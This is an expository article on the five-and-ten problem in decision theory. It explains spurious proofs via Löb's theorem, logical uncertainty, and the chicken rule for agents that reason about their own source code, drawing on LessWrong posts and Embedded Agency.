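# The five-and-ten decision problem and logical uncertainty

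## The choice between $5 and $10, and the question about logical uncertainty

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory about agents that can reason about their own programs. An agent that wants only money may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Nobody tries to predict its choice, neither bill has a hidden drawback, and the agent knows what both are worth, so it should take the $10. Yet several natural designs for such an agent allow an argument, with no obvious error, that leads the agent to take the $5. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, an internet forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, where by 2011 people were trying to write decision theories precise enough for a program to follow.

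A textbook agent is separate from its problem and picks the largest payoff from a given list of options. The agent in this puzzle is a program, A, and the world is another program, U, which runs A and pays $5 or $10 depending on its answer. A has the text of both programs and must work out what each answer would bring. Since A is deterministic, it returns only one answer, and the sentence "A returns the other one" is mathematically false, just as "7 is even" is. Yet A has to consider both answers to compare its options.

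A programmer could avoid the problem by writing an agent that reads the numbers on the bills and takes the larger one. That would work here but in few other cases, because most options don't come with known payoffs. The puzzle uses bills because the right choice is obvious, so anyone can see when a general method gets it wrong.

### Two arguments for taking the $5

The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* gives two informal versions of the problem. They are easy to confuse, but the reasoning goes wrong at a different step in each.

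In the money-maximiser version, the agent knows that it always takes whatever is worth most. To compare the bills, it supposes that it takes the $5. It infers that the $5 must be worth more than the $10, and therefore takes the $5. The inference about the bills' worth is valid, since it follows from the supposition and what the agent knows about itself. The agent's mistake is to treat a supposition it made only to compare the bills as evidence about which is worth more.

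The false-antecedent version, sometimes called the heavy ghost problem, needs an agent with a more explicit rule. The agent looks through all sentences of the form "if A takes X, then the utility is y" (the antecedent is "A takes X"), finds the one with the largest y, and takes that X. It reasons as follows.

1. The $10 is worth more than the $5.
2. So A, which picks the best option, will never take the $5.
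3. So "A takes the $5" is false.
4. A false sentence implies anything, so "if A takes the $5, then the utility is a million" is true.
5. A million beats ten, so A takes the $5.

People on the forum once disagreed about which of these was the five-and-ten problem. Luke Muehlhauser's *So You Want to Save the World* (2011), a list of open problems in making advanced AI safe, mentioned the five-and-ten problem as a bug in timeless decision theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this theory, in which an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of the computation it runs. When a reader asked what the problem was, someone replied with the researcher Stuart Armstrong's explanation, the false-antecedent version, and added that some people thought Gary Drescher's account was more accurate. One commenter objected that Armstrong had described a different problem. The commenter said that a forum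 member called cousin_it had already resolved that problem in the setting of a recent write-up, and that the real five-and-ten problem was the money-maximiser argument.

The objection has some merit. As another commenter in the same thread pointed out, an agent that concludes it will certainly not take the $5, and then takes it, has concluded something false. If the agent's proofs are sound, it can never reach step 2, so the argument does not apply to it. *5-and-10* concludes that whether a given program is vulnerable depends on what the program may deduce about itself.

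A sound agent can still fail if the bills are swapped. Suppose the agent proves "if A takes the $10, then the utility is 0" and therefore takes the $5. Now "A takes the $10" is false, so the sentence it proved is true and no contradiction arises. Such a claim is a spurious counterfactual, a claim about an untaken action that the agent can prove or believe only because it does not take the action. This version combines the two informal ones, since it requires both the agent's knowledge of how it chooses and a false antecedent. So the dispute over the name matters less than it seemed to in 2011, but an explanation that gives only one of the two arguments leaves out half of the mechanism.

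Other readers doubted that the problem mattered. One remarked that an agent unable to solve it would be much less intelligent than a human. The reply was that such an agent would indeed be unlikely to build interstellar spaceships, but that knowing this does not help anyone build an agent that is immune to the problem. Some people also object that "I maximise money" is an empirical claim, which the agent should give up once it sees itself reach for the $5. This objection is fair for a person, but for a program that has its own source code, the claim is closer to a theorem about what the code does, and the program has to decide whether to use it before it observes anything.

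### "If", "provable" and "expected"

The later arguments need five pieces of equipment, all of them standard except the last.

*Material implication* is the "if … then" of formal logic, written P → Q. It is false when P is true and Q is false, and true in every other case, so "If 7 is even, then the moon is made of cheese" is true. Mathematicians accept this because they use P → Q to derive Q once they have established P, which they can't do if P is false. An agent that reads P → Q as "if I did P, then Q would happen" is misreading it, because P → Q is true whenever the agent doesn't do P, regardless of what would happen if it did.

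The provability symbol □ is defined so that □P means "Peano arithmetic (PA) proves P". PA is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, and it can also express statements about what programs do. For instance, □(17 is prime) is true, because a finite check of possible divisors gives a proof. □P and P are different claims, and PA cannot in general prove that □P implies P.

*Löb's theorem* states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P, where □P means that P is provable in PA. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* uses a toy example to show why this matters for an agent that acts on proofs about itself. The agent can drink coffee, worth 1, or kill itself, worth −100. It is programmed to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. A proof that it will kill itself would therefore make it do so, and PA can prove this from the program. By Löb's theorem, PA then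 proves that the agent will kill itself, so it does. An agent that ranks actions by what it can prove about them may contain a similar instruction without its designer having noticed.

*Conditional expected utility* is the average utility an agent expects given that it takes a certain action. With U for the payoff and A for the action,

EU(a) = Σ u · P(U = u | A = a), summed over the possible payoffs u,

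where P(U = u | A = a) is P(U = u and A = a) divided by P(A = a). Philosophers call the rule "take the action with the highest conditional expected utility" evidential decision theory. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.02 to taking the $10 and receiving $10, and 0.08 to taking the $10 and receiving nothing. Then EU($10) = (0.02 × 10 + 0.08 × 0) / 0.10 = 2. If it expects $5 from taking the $5, it takes the $5. And if it is certain that it will not take the $10, the formula asks it to divide zero by zero.

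*Logical counterfactuals* are claims about what would happen if a program returned something other than what it does return. For example, suppose A in fact returns 5. Most people would call it true that if A had returned 10, U would have paid 10, but there is no agreed theory of what this claim means. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein call counterfactuals with logically impossible antecedents "counterpossibles", and argue that agents embedded in their own environment need a decision theory that can handle them.

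Much of the difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed when the antecedent changes. The computer scientist Gary Drescher made this point with an example similar to the money-maximiser argument, in which an agent considers an action A6 and concludes that, if it chose A6, A6 must have been better than the alternative A7. He agreed that timeless decision theory avoids this mistake. He took the example to show only that a counterfactual needs some specification of what to hold fixed, and that different specifications give different senses of "if". This explains the money-maximiser argument rather well. An agent that supposes it takes the $5 can hold fixed that it maximises money, but then it has to suppose that the bills have different values. Or it can hold the values fixed and suppose that it does not maximise money. The agent can compare the bills only if it holds their values fixed, and formal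 logic gives it no reason to prefer that choice.

### Uncertainty about things that already follow

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Qiaochu Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, introduces it with the digit of pi at position 10^100. Most people, if pressed, would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth, but the definition of pi fixes the digit, and only a lack of computing power keeps anyone from knowing it. Mathematicians routinely hold beliefs like this. Before trying any divisors of a very large number N, a mathematician can reasonably give it a probability of about 1 / ln N of being prime, even though N either is prime or is not.

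Ordinary probability theory has no room for these beliefs. Yuan sets out three conditions for a coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences:

- a logical truth has probability 1;
- equivalent sentences have equal probability;
- the probability of φ is that of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ".

A coherent agent that gives the axioms of PA probability 1 must also give probability 1 to every theorem of PA, including the one that states the 10^100th digit of pi, because every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth given the axioms. Philosophers call this idealising assumption logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. According to a theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, an assignment that gives every axiom probability 1 is coherent exactly when its probabilities are the chances that a sentence is true in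 a randomly drawn model of the axioms, that is, in a structure that satisfies them. Theorems are true in all the models, so the agent can be uncertain only about sentences that the axioms leave open, which do not include statements of particular digits of pi.

Bayesian updating relies on the same assumption, because it uses the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis, and an agent has to know what the hypothesis implies to state that probability.

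Attempts to do without the assumption go back at least to 1967, when the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a person's probabilities need to respect only the logical relations that person has recognised. In 2004, Gaifman described probabilities for an agent with limited deductive resources, which have to be coherent only over a restricted set of sentences. In *prior over assertions*, a 2009 message to a mailing list, Abram Demski considered building a distribution over sentences of logic similar to the one in Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which weights computer programs by their simplicity. His 2012 paper, *Logical Prior Probability*, developed the idea. It draws sentences at random, short ones more often, and keeps each one that does not contradict those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the resulting theory. A computer can approximate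 these probabilities step by step, so it has usable numbers before it has finished the logical deductions. Logical inductors, introduced in 2016, are a much stronger solution to the same problem.

These proposals all aim to assign a reasonable probability to a sentence whose truth the agent has not yet settled. The wiki entry *Logical Uncertainty* uses a bet to show why that may not be enough for an agent that must also act. Someone is offered a bet on whether the 10^100th digit of pi is odd, and assigns probability one half each to odd and even. Call whichever of the two claims is false Q. A false sentence implies anything, so Q implies that the bettor wins a billion dollars. Since Q has probability one half, the bet must by this reasoning be worth at least $500 million. The probabilities are fine, but the argument reaches this absurd result by treating a material implication as a statement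 of what would happen if Q were true. The same mistake occurs in the false-antecedent version of the five-and-ten problem.

### Is the one problem part of the other?

Muehlhauser listed the five-and-ten problem under decision theory and gave the ideal treatment of logical uncertainty a separate entry. But in the comments, one participant guessed that the solution would be a way to compute "if do(action), then the universe pays x", where "do" stood for things nobody yet understood about logical uncertainty. One of these was how a program could separate its output from the computation that produces it, and so temporarily ignore the fact that it maximises utility.

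Demski had posted an informal list of open problems in designing AI with good goals, and a reader later asked him whether logical uncertainty covered the "5 and 10" family of problems. He answered that he saw the problem as a feature of a solution to logical uncertainty combined with a technique for making decisions with it.

In the list itself, Demski had split logical uncertainty into an "easy" part and an "impossible" part. The easy part is assigning probabilities to the results of computations that do finish but that one has no time to run. The impossible part includes questions such as whether a program ever finishes. He thought a prior over sentences, like his own, had mostly solved the easy part. The output of A belongs to the easy part, since A finishes and returns a bill. If good probabilities for such outputs were enough to solve the five-and-ten problem, it should have been mostly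 solved too. By placing the fault in the combination, Demski allowed that a theory might give good probabilities and still lead an agent to take the $5.

Whether he was right depends on what a theory of logical uncertainty has to provide. On a narrow reading, it provides good probabilities for logical sentences: one tenth for the unknown digit, and a number close to 1 for a sentence the agent has nearly proved. On a broad reading, it must also provide sensible probabilities conditional on sentences the agent knows to be false. An agent that knows it will take the $5 would still have to assign a high value to P(U = 10 | A = 10), where the usual formula gives 0/0. The broad reading makes logical counterfactuals part of the theory, so the theory covers the five-and-ten problem almost by definition. The remark about "do" suggests this reading. On the narrow reading, the question is open, and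 settling it requires examining particular agents.

When an agent ends up with the wrong bill, it helps to ask whether better beliefs alone would fix the fault, and whether a different decision rule alone would. "Better" is meant in the narrow sense here, since otherwise better beliefs would always fix the fault. The new decision rule has to be general, which excludes "take the larger bill". If better beliefs fix the fault and no change of rule does, that is evidence for subsumption, and the reverse result is evidence against it. If either change works, the case alone is weak evidence either way. If neither works alone, Demski's word "combined" is accurate.

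The bettor on the digit of pi is the simpler case, because better beliefs would fix his mistake. Once he has computed the digit, Q has probability 0 and the imaginary billion drops out of the sum. A different decision rule would also work, without any computing, if it took the payoff under Q from the terms of the bet and ignored what follows from Q only because Q is false. The agent choosing between the two bills has a harder problem. The bettor loses nothing by ruling out Q, which is a state of the world, but the agent's false sentence describes one of its own options. The more certain the agent becomes that it will take the $5, the less it can learn from its probabilities about taking the $10.

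## An agent that proves it should take the $5

The trouble does not depend on probabilities. An agent can act only on mathematical proofs, prove nothing false, and still take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, present such an agent as a pair of short programs. In plain pseudocode they read:

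```
A():
    for some time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y:
        return 5
    otherwise:
        return 10

U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

The universe U pays out whatever number A returns. Each program refers to the text of the other, which is possible through quining, a standard technique for writing a program that contains a description of its own code. If the proof search runs long enough, A always returns 5. This is surprising because A takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Only three of the nine sentences it tries to prove have x greater than y, and given how U is defined, none of the three seems provable.

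### The derivation

Let P be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

The second half wrongly describes what would happen if the agent took the $10. Assume for now that the search is long enough to find a proof of P if one exists.

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. The search reaches a proof of P. Here x is 5 and y is 0, so x > y, and A returns 5.
3. U runs A, gets 5 and returns 5. So "A = 5 → U = 5" is true.
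4. A does not return 10. So "A = 10 → U = 0" is true, because its antecedent is false.
5. Lines 3 and 4 together give P. So if PA proves P, then P is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 only trace what two short programs do, and PA can carry out that kind of reasoning. So PA proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. The search reaches the proof, and A returns 5.

Up to line 6, we have no reason to think that P has a proof. We have shown only that if P has a proof, then P is true. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of P.

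The proof of that step starts with a sentence L, built by Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences, that is equivalent in PA to "if PA proves L, then P". Suppose PA proves L. Then PA proves "if PA proves L, then P". It also proves "PA proves L", because it can check any proof that exists. Together these give a proof of P in PA, and by line 5, P is true. All of this reasoning can be carried out inside PA, so PA proves "if PA proves L, then P" without assuming that it proves L. That sentence is equivalent to L, so PA proves L, and therefore P.

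This proof depends only on how A reacts to a proof of P and what U pays when A returns 5. It doesn't use what U pays when A returns 10.

Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. They add that the error is stable, because further thinking does not remove it.

PA can prove the implication in line 6, "if P is provable, then P is true", from A's code, because P is about what A does and A acts on proofs of P. This does not require a general proof that whatever PA proves is true. A reader of *pitfalls with proofs*, a LessWrong post about an agent of this kind, objected that a consistent system as strong as PA cannot prove such an implication, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency. The objection is correct for an arbitrary P but does not apply to this one.

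### A search that has to stop

Line 2 is more doubtful, because A has limited time and P might have a proof that the search never reaches. A would then return 10, U would pay 10, and P would be false. The text of the programs therefore supports only a weaker version of line 5: if P has a proof *within the search limit*, then P is true. Löb's theorem requires the stronger version, in which a proof of any length makes P true. This gap does not by itself show that the whole argument fails for any program that could actually run.

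Critch (2016) closed this gap with a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof lengths. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of length at most n". Instead of one sentence, the theorem deals with a family of sentences p(k), one for each number k, and with a search limit f(k) that grows with k. If PA proves

for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is some threshold beyond which PA proves p(k) for every k.

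The theorem has two conditions. First, PA must prove the implication for all k at once, not just case by case. Second, the search limit f(k) must grow fast enough to leave room for proofs about proofs. If E(n) bounds the length of a proof that some sentence has a proof of length n, then f(k) must grow faster than E applied to any multiple of log k. The logarithm appears because writing down the number k takes only about log k symbols. This second condition is mild, and a limit of k is enough in Critch's example.

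The argument extends to a family of agents in which the k-th agent searches all proofs up to length f(k). Lines 2 to 5 are the same for each agent, so PA can prove the weaker implication for all k at once. By Critch's theorem, PA then proves P for every agent above the threshold. For large k, the search also reaches this proof, because one fixed proof covers all large values of k and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so the result fits within the limit. For small k the theorem does not apply, and an agent whose search is too short to find the spurious proof takes the $10 by default, so this agent does worse when it has enough time to find the proof.

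Critch had doubted the bounded result. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, a post on his website, he wrote that several people had told him they expected it to hold, but that he had never seen a satisfactory proof. He suspected that nobody had written one up because the claim might be false. His main application was to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, up to length k, that its opponent will cooperate. When k is large, two FairBots that play each other both find such a proof and cooperate. A proof that makes itself true can therefore benefit an agent, as it does FairBot, even though A loses $5 because of one.

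Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that the theorem might well be true but questioned its use because of the threshold. The axioms of PA have non-standard models, structures that satisfy all the axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. No agent that reasons in PA can rule out that it is working in such a model. If the threshold were one of the extra numbers, no program that runs for an ordinary length of time would ever pass it. This worry seems misplaced, because the theorem is a statement of ordinary mathematics about which texts are proofs in PA, and its threshold is an ordinary number. The program searches through actual finite texts, so it finds the proof if it exists, whatever other models the axioms have.

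### A valid proof from a malicious searcher

An earlier version of the agent in *Embedded Agency* appears in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a 2010 post by Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote on LessWrong as cousin_it. Slepnev imagined a deterministic world program that calls a deterministic agent program and returns a utility. For each action, the agent tries to prove a sentence of the form "if I take this action, the utility is n", and it takes the action with the largest n. He based the design on earlier work, including updateless decision theory (UDT), the proposal to follow the policy that looked best before one observed anything.

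Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that spurious proofs could mislead such an agent. Two other forum members, Vladimir Nesov and orthonormal, asked for a formal example, and in March 2012 cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, supplied one. It divides the work between two programs. The agent A does not have to search for a proof. It receives one from outside and checks it:

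```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    otherwise:     return 10

A(proof):
    if the proof is valid and shows, for some a and u, that
        "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u":
        return a
    otherwise:
        choose an action by other means
```

Action 1 corresponds to the $5 bill. A checks for a sentence that amounts to "a brings u, and nothing else brings more". The program Q supplies the proof, and it is needed so that the proof can refer to itself. In a first attempt without Q, the proof had to contain statements about A's response to that same proof, but a text can't quote itself in full. With Q, the proof can use the short phrase "the output of Q" instead.

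Let X be the sentence "A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5". Let Q search through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and return that proof. If X has a proof, Q finds it and passes it to A, which confirms that it is valid and returns 1. U then pays 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because A returned 1. This means that X is true if it has a proof. PA proves this, so by Löb's theorem X does have a proof. The agent ends up with $5 when it could have had $10.

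Q has no search limit, so the original form of Löb's theorem applies and the example does not depend on Critch's later result. However, Q has to enumerate proofs in order, which takes exponentially long. After trying and failing to construct a program that could write down the self-referring proof directly, cousin_it asked in the comments whether one could exist.

The example is malicious because Q ignores every proof except the spurious one. Nesov pointed out in the comments that an ordinary proof searcher accepts any proof it finds. The example also requires A to act on whatever Q returns. Checking the proof does not protect A, because the proof is valid. The same construction works for any action, not just action 1, so cousin_it concluded that valid mathematical arguments can make such an agent choose anything.

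### Defaults and search orders

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a short note by Fallenstein from a research workshop in December 2013, compares Slepnev's agent with a design by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that takes an action only after proving that the action achieves a fixed goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent does not have the problem, because it proves something only about the action it goes on to take. The antecedent of "if the agent takes this action, the goal is achieved" is then true, so the implication cannot be vacuously true.

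An agent that only needs a utility of at least 7 has the same structure. To take the $5, it would need a proof of "A = 5 → U ≥ 7". If it then took the $5, the sentence would be false, and PA does not prove false sentences. So it takes the $10. A maximiser has to compare actions, so it also needs sentences about the actions it rejects.

Real agents rarely find the best possible action, let alone prove that it is the best, so a designer might settle for less. Fallenstein considered an agent that takes a default action unless it can prove that another action does better. If the default is to take the $10, this is essentially the agent in *Embedded Agency*, and it takes the $5.

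This happens because "A returns 5" is easier to prove than "A returns 10". "A returns 5" follows from the existence of a proof, which A can find. "A returns 10" follows only if no such proof exists. PA cannot prove, for any sentence, that the sentence has no proof of any length. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving this would prove PA's own consistency. The default protects the agent only while the agent finds no argument against the default, and Löb's theorem provides such an argument.

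The program does favour the $5 in one respect, since finding a proof can make it take the $5 but never the $10. Demski and Garrabrant concede this and consider a fairer agent, which looks for any proof of what the two actions yield and then takes the better action. Its choice depends on the order in which it tries proofs. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10 in the simple universe above, because two lines of U's code show that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 10.

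This safety may not last in a more complicated universe. cousin_it described a version of U that runs a long calculation in its "otherwise" branch before it pays the 10. If the calculation takes a million steps, a proof that the better action pays 10 generally has to follow all of them. The spurious proof stays about as short as before, since it doesn't depend on what that branch returns. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs, which is a reasonable design choice, could therefore find the spurious proof first. If the long branch pays 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the correct action, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the fault.

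It is less clear how likely this is for an honest searcher. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a post on the same forum, objected that the agent cannot establish line 2 of the derivation if it stops at the first useful proof. Even if P has a proof, the agent might first find a proof that favours the $10 and stop there. To rule this out, the agent would have to know that no rival proof comes earlier. The post argued that the only way to ensure this is to program the agent to search only for a proof of P, in which case it is unsurprising that the agent never gets more than $5.

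The first half of this objection is sound, and cousin_it had made the same point in 2012. When a commenter proposed a universe designed to mislead an honest shortest-first searcher, cousin_it replied that "if S is provable, then S" no longer follows from reading the programs, because the agent could find a different proof earlier. The commenter tried several repairs, most of which failed in the discussion. What an agent knows about the order of its own search also matters for the chicken rule.

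The second half does not fit the agent in *Embedded Agency*, which looks for proofs of nine sentences. That agent does not stop when it finds a genuine proof that favours the $10, and any proof with x > y makes it return 5, so line 2 holds whatever order the proofs come in. It also returns 10 when its time runs out, whereas the agent in the objection would run forever. The agent with a default therefore provably fails, given enough search time. The shortest-first agent might also fail, and its designer has no general way to rule that out. A reply to the post accepted that breakdowns are not inevitable, but compared the problem to a test, which often requires breaking an algorithm on purpose to learn about it.

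### Why a proof of one's choice is no reason for it

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* locates the error elsewhere, arguing that A, like the agent in its coffee example, treats a proof that it will do something as a reason to do it. The claim is correct. If PA proves "A = 5", it also proves "A = 10 → U = 0", because the antecedent is false, and "A = 5 → U = 5", which follows from the text of U. Together these two statements are P, and a proof of P makes A return 5. So A in effect follows the instruction "if you can prove that you will take the $5, take it".

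This fails as an objection to the puzzle, since everyone agrees that A has no good reason to take the $5, but it is a useful diagnosis because it suggests a repair. The post proposes an agent that numbers its decisions. For each available action, the agent considers a copy of itself that takes that action immediately when it reaches the decision in question. It then picks the action whose copy does best. The copy assigned to take the $10 does take it, so the conditional about that copy has a true antecedent and is not vacuously true.

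One commenter observed that this solves the problem by restoring a clean boundary between the decision process and the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about decision problems in general. Before anyone can ask how a different agent would do in the same universe, someone must have separated the agent from the rest of that universe, and they consider this most of the work. In U the separation is easy because A appears by name, but an agent that has to find itself in a large, messy world has no such label.

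People also have absurd thoughts about options they reject. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone who knows they will take the $10 and, imagining taking the $5 instead, might think, "I'd have to be blind!" This thought is harmless because the $5 is the worse option. A, however, knows that it will take the $5, and its absurd prediction about the $10 keeps it from ever finding out what the $10 would have brought.

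### Whether beliefs or the rule are at fault

Neither better beliefs nor more logical knowledge would help this agent. It has no degrees of belief to improve, and everything it proves is true, including P. An agent that knew every theorem of PA would also know P, so by A's rule it would return 5. The agent does better if its search is too short to find a proof of P, because it then takes the $10 by default. A good method for assigning probabilities to unproved sentences would, if anything, make it confident of P sooner.

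A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* nevertheless called the problem "an exercise in logical uncertainty". His proposed agent estimates probabilities for the payoffs and compares conditional expected utilities. This would mean dividing by zero once the agent was certain of its choice, so he added an instruction that if the agent ever proves it will take an action, it immediately takes a different one. That instruction is a form of the chicken rule, which changes how the agent decides and doesn't require probabilities. He also admitted that he was assuming the agent is good at logical uncertainty.

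Changing the decision rule helps. Fallenstein's comparison shows this most directly, because an agent that wants at least 7 takes the $10 with the same logic, the same universe and the same powers of proof. This rule is not yet general enough, since someone has to choose the 7, and with a threshold of 4 the agent could take the $5. The agent that compares copies of itself needs no threshold, but it has to be told where in the world it is. Both repairs leave the agent's knowledge of PA unchanged and change only which sentences it consults before it acts, so the fault for an agent that acts on proofs is in its decision rule.

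## An agent that does the opposite of what it proves about itself

An agent that acts on proofs gets into trouble when it can prove that it will not take the $10, because it can then prove any payoff for the $10. In April 2011, Vladimir Nesov thought of an instruction that keeps the agent from proving that it will reject an action: if an action implies an absurdity, perform it immediately. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built an agent around this instruction, now known as the chicken rule. With PA as the proof system, the agent reads:

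```
A():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() ≠ a":
            return a
    for each action a:
        find a number u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
        if there is no such u, stop without an answer
    return the action with the largest u
```

The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether a given program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof of a sentence stops exactly when a proof exists, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether PA proves the sentence. An earlier agent of Slepnev's searched for proofs up to a length limit, and he disliked the limit because nothing in the universe program determined what it should be.

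The first loop is the chicken rule, named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Here the agent, A, threatens to make PA wrong by taking any action that PA proves it will not take. But PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, so it never proves that A will not take the $10 or that A will not take the $5. A therefore never acts on the rule, although the rule has to be in its code for the argument to work.

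This also stops the agent from taking the $5. The text of U gives a short proof of "A = 10 → U = 10". If PA also proved "A = 10 → U = 0", U would have to return two different numbers if A took the $10, so PA would prove that A does not take the $10. PA does not prove this, so each bill has exactly one provable payoff, the true one, and the agent takes the $10. A proof of the spurious sentence would now trigger the chicken rule instead of making the agent take the $5. PA therefore can't prove that the sentence is true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

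Slepnev's own example was Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second box, which holds $1,000. U runs A once to decide whether to fill the closed box and once to determine the payout. PA can prove from the text of U that leaving the second box brings $1,000,000 and that taking both brings $1,000. The chicken rule excludes any other provable payoffs, so the agent leaves the $1,000.

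Slepnev first wrote that a proof of "A ≠ a" would make the proof system inconsistent, and a reader corrected this to unsound. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" illustrates the difference, because it is consistent if PA is, yet it proves a falsehood. The comments then worked out what the rule requires. For the action that A checks first, PA's consistency is enough. If PA proves that A will not take this action, it can also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that A does take the action, which is a contradiction. For the action that A checks second, PA would also have to prove that the first check fails, which it can't do without assuming its own consistency. A proof that A will not take the second action therefore shows only that PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" is inconsistent. Few mathematicians worry that either theory is inconsistent.

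### Agents that know their search order

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, asked which agents without an explicit chicken rule still take the best action. The paper starts from a known gap in the argument that the agent takes the $5, which works only if the agent knows that no rival proof comes first. If the argument worked without this knowledge, similar reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. So Benson-Tilsen studied agents that know their search order.

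For each action, such an agent goes down a list of possible outcomes, asks the oracle whether PA proves "if A takes this action, the utility is y" for each outcome y, and stores the first y for which the answer is yes. Then it takes the action with the largest stored y, using a fixed rule for ties. The universe must be simple enough for PA to prove the true outcome of every action.

For each action, the agent always stores either the true outcome, u, or the first outcome on its list, f. If it reaches u, it is sure to get a yes. If it gets a yes before u, then PA proves two different outcomes for the action, so PA proves that the agent does not take it. PA then proves every implication about the action, including the one with f, so the agent must have stopped at f.

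Two definitions are enough to predict the choice, leaving ties aside:

- Action k *dominates* action i if both u_k and f_k are larger than f_i.
- An action is *safe* if it dominates every action with a better true outcome, and no action with a worse true outcome dominates it.

Benson-Tilsen proved that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it.

Suppose the agent tries 5 first for the $5 and 0 first for the $10. Then u = 5 and f = 5 for the $5, and u = 10 and f = 0 for the $10. The $5 dominates the $10 because its u and f are both larger than 0. The $10 is the only better action, so the $5 is safe, the $10 is not, and the agent takes the $5.

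The reason is once again Löb's theorem. If PA proves that A will not take the $10, A stores 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it takes the $5. So if "A ≠ 10" is provable, it is true, and PA can prove this implication from A's source code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A ≠ 10".

Now suppose that the possible outcomes are 0, 5 and 10, and that the agent tries 10 first for both bills. The $5 would dominate the $10 only if its true outcome, 5, were larger than 10. It isn't, so the $10 is safe and the agent takes it. Other settings give mixed results:

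| First outcome tried for the $5 | First outcome tried for the $10 | Does the $5 dominate the $10? | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | yes | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | yes | $5 |
| 0 | 5 | no | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | no | $10 |

The third setting works only because the pessimistic first guess happens to belong to the worse bill. If the bills changed places, the agent would be back in the first row. A designer who doesn't know the payoffs in advance wants a setting that works for any payoffs. According to Benson-Tilsen's corollary, the only two settings that guarantee this start every list with the highest possible outcome or with ∞, a made-up outcome that counts as larger than any number.

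The version with ∞ amounts to the chicken rule. If PA proved that A will not take some action, A would store ∞ for that action. A would then have to take an action with ∞ stored, which PA has proved it does not take. Since PA is sound, there is no such proof.

To prove the corollary, take the action with the lowest f and suppose that some possible outcome y is higher than f. Another action might really bring y, in which case it dominates the first action and the agent never takes the first, however much it would bring. This argument assumes that the first action could bring an outcome better than y, which may not be possible when the list of outcomes is short. Suppose two bills can each be worth 0, 5 or 10, and ties go to the second bill. The agent tries 10 first for the first bill and 5 first for the second. It could wrongly reject the second bill only if the first were worth more than 5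 and the second were worth more still, which is impossible. So this agent always gets the best outcome, although its list for the second bill starts too low. The exception works only because no outcome lies between 5 and 10, and it gives a designer no general alternative.

### Agents that seem to need no chicken rule

A comment on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a post about agents that assign probabilities to logical sentences, claims that agents defined in provability logic or given a halting oracle need no chicken rule. If so, the corollary seems wrong.

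Provability logic is the logic of the symbol □. An agent in this setting is a sentence that refers to its own provable consequences. cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, a post that was already on the forum in 2014, begins with an agent A that satisfies

A ↔ □(A → O).

Here O is the desired outcome, and A is true exactly when PA proves "A → O". For the two bills, let A mean "the agent takes the $10" and O mean "the agent gets $10". O is then equivalent to A, so PA trivially proves "A → O". A is therefore true, and the agent takes the $10.

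With more actions and outcomes, the agent collects every provable sentence of the form "if action a, then outcome o" and takes the action paired with the best outcome. In the comments, cousin_it said that the chicken rule had disappeared and that he no longer remembered why it had been needed.

The rule is still implicit in the search order. Collecting all the provable pairs and choosing the best one has the same effect as going through the outcomes from best to worst and stopping at the first that some action provably brings. This agent's lists all start with the highest possible outcome, which is the corollary's other setting. Demski made the same point in the comments on cousin_it's post, arguing that if this agent could prove that it will not take an action, it could prove an arbitrarily good outcome for that action and would therefore choose it. Fallenstein added that the 2011 agent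 needed the explicit rule because it looked for only one utility value per action.

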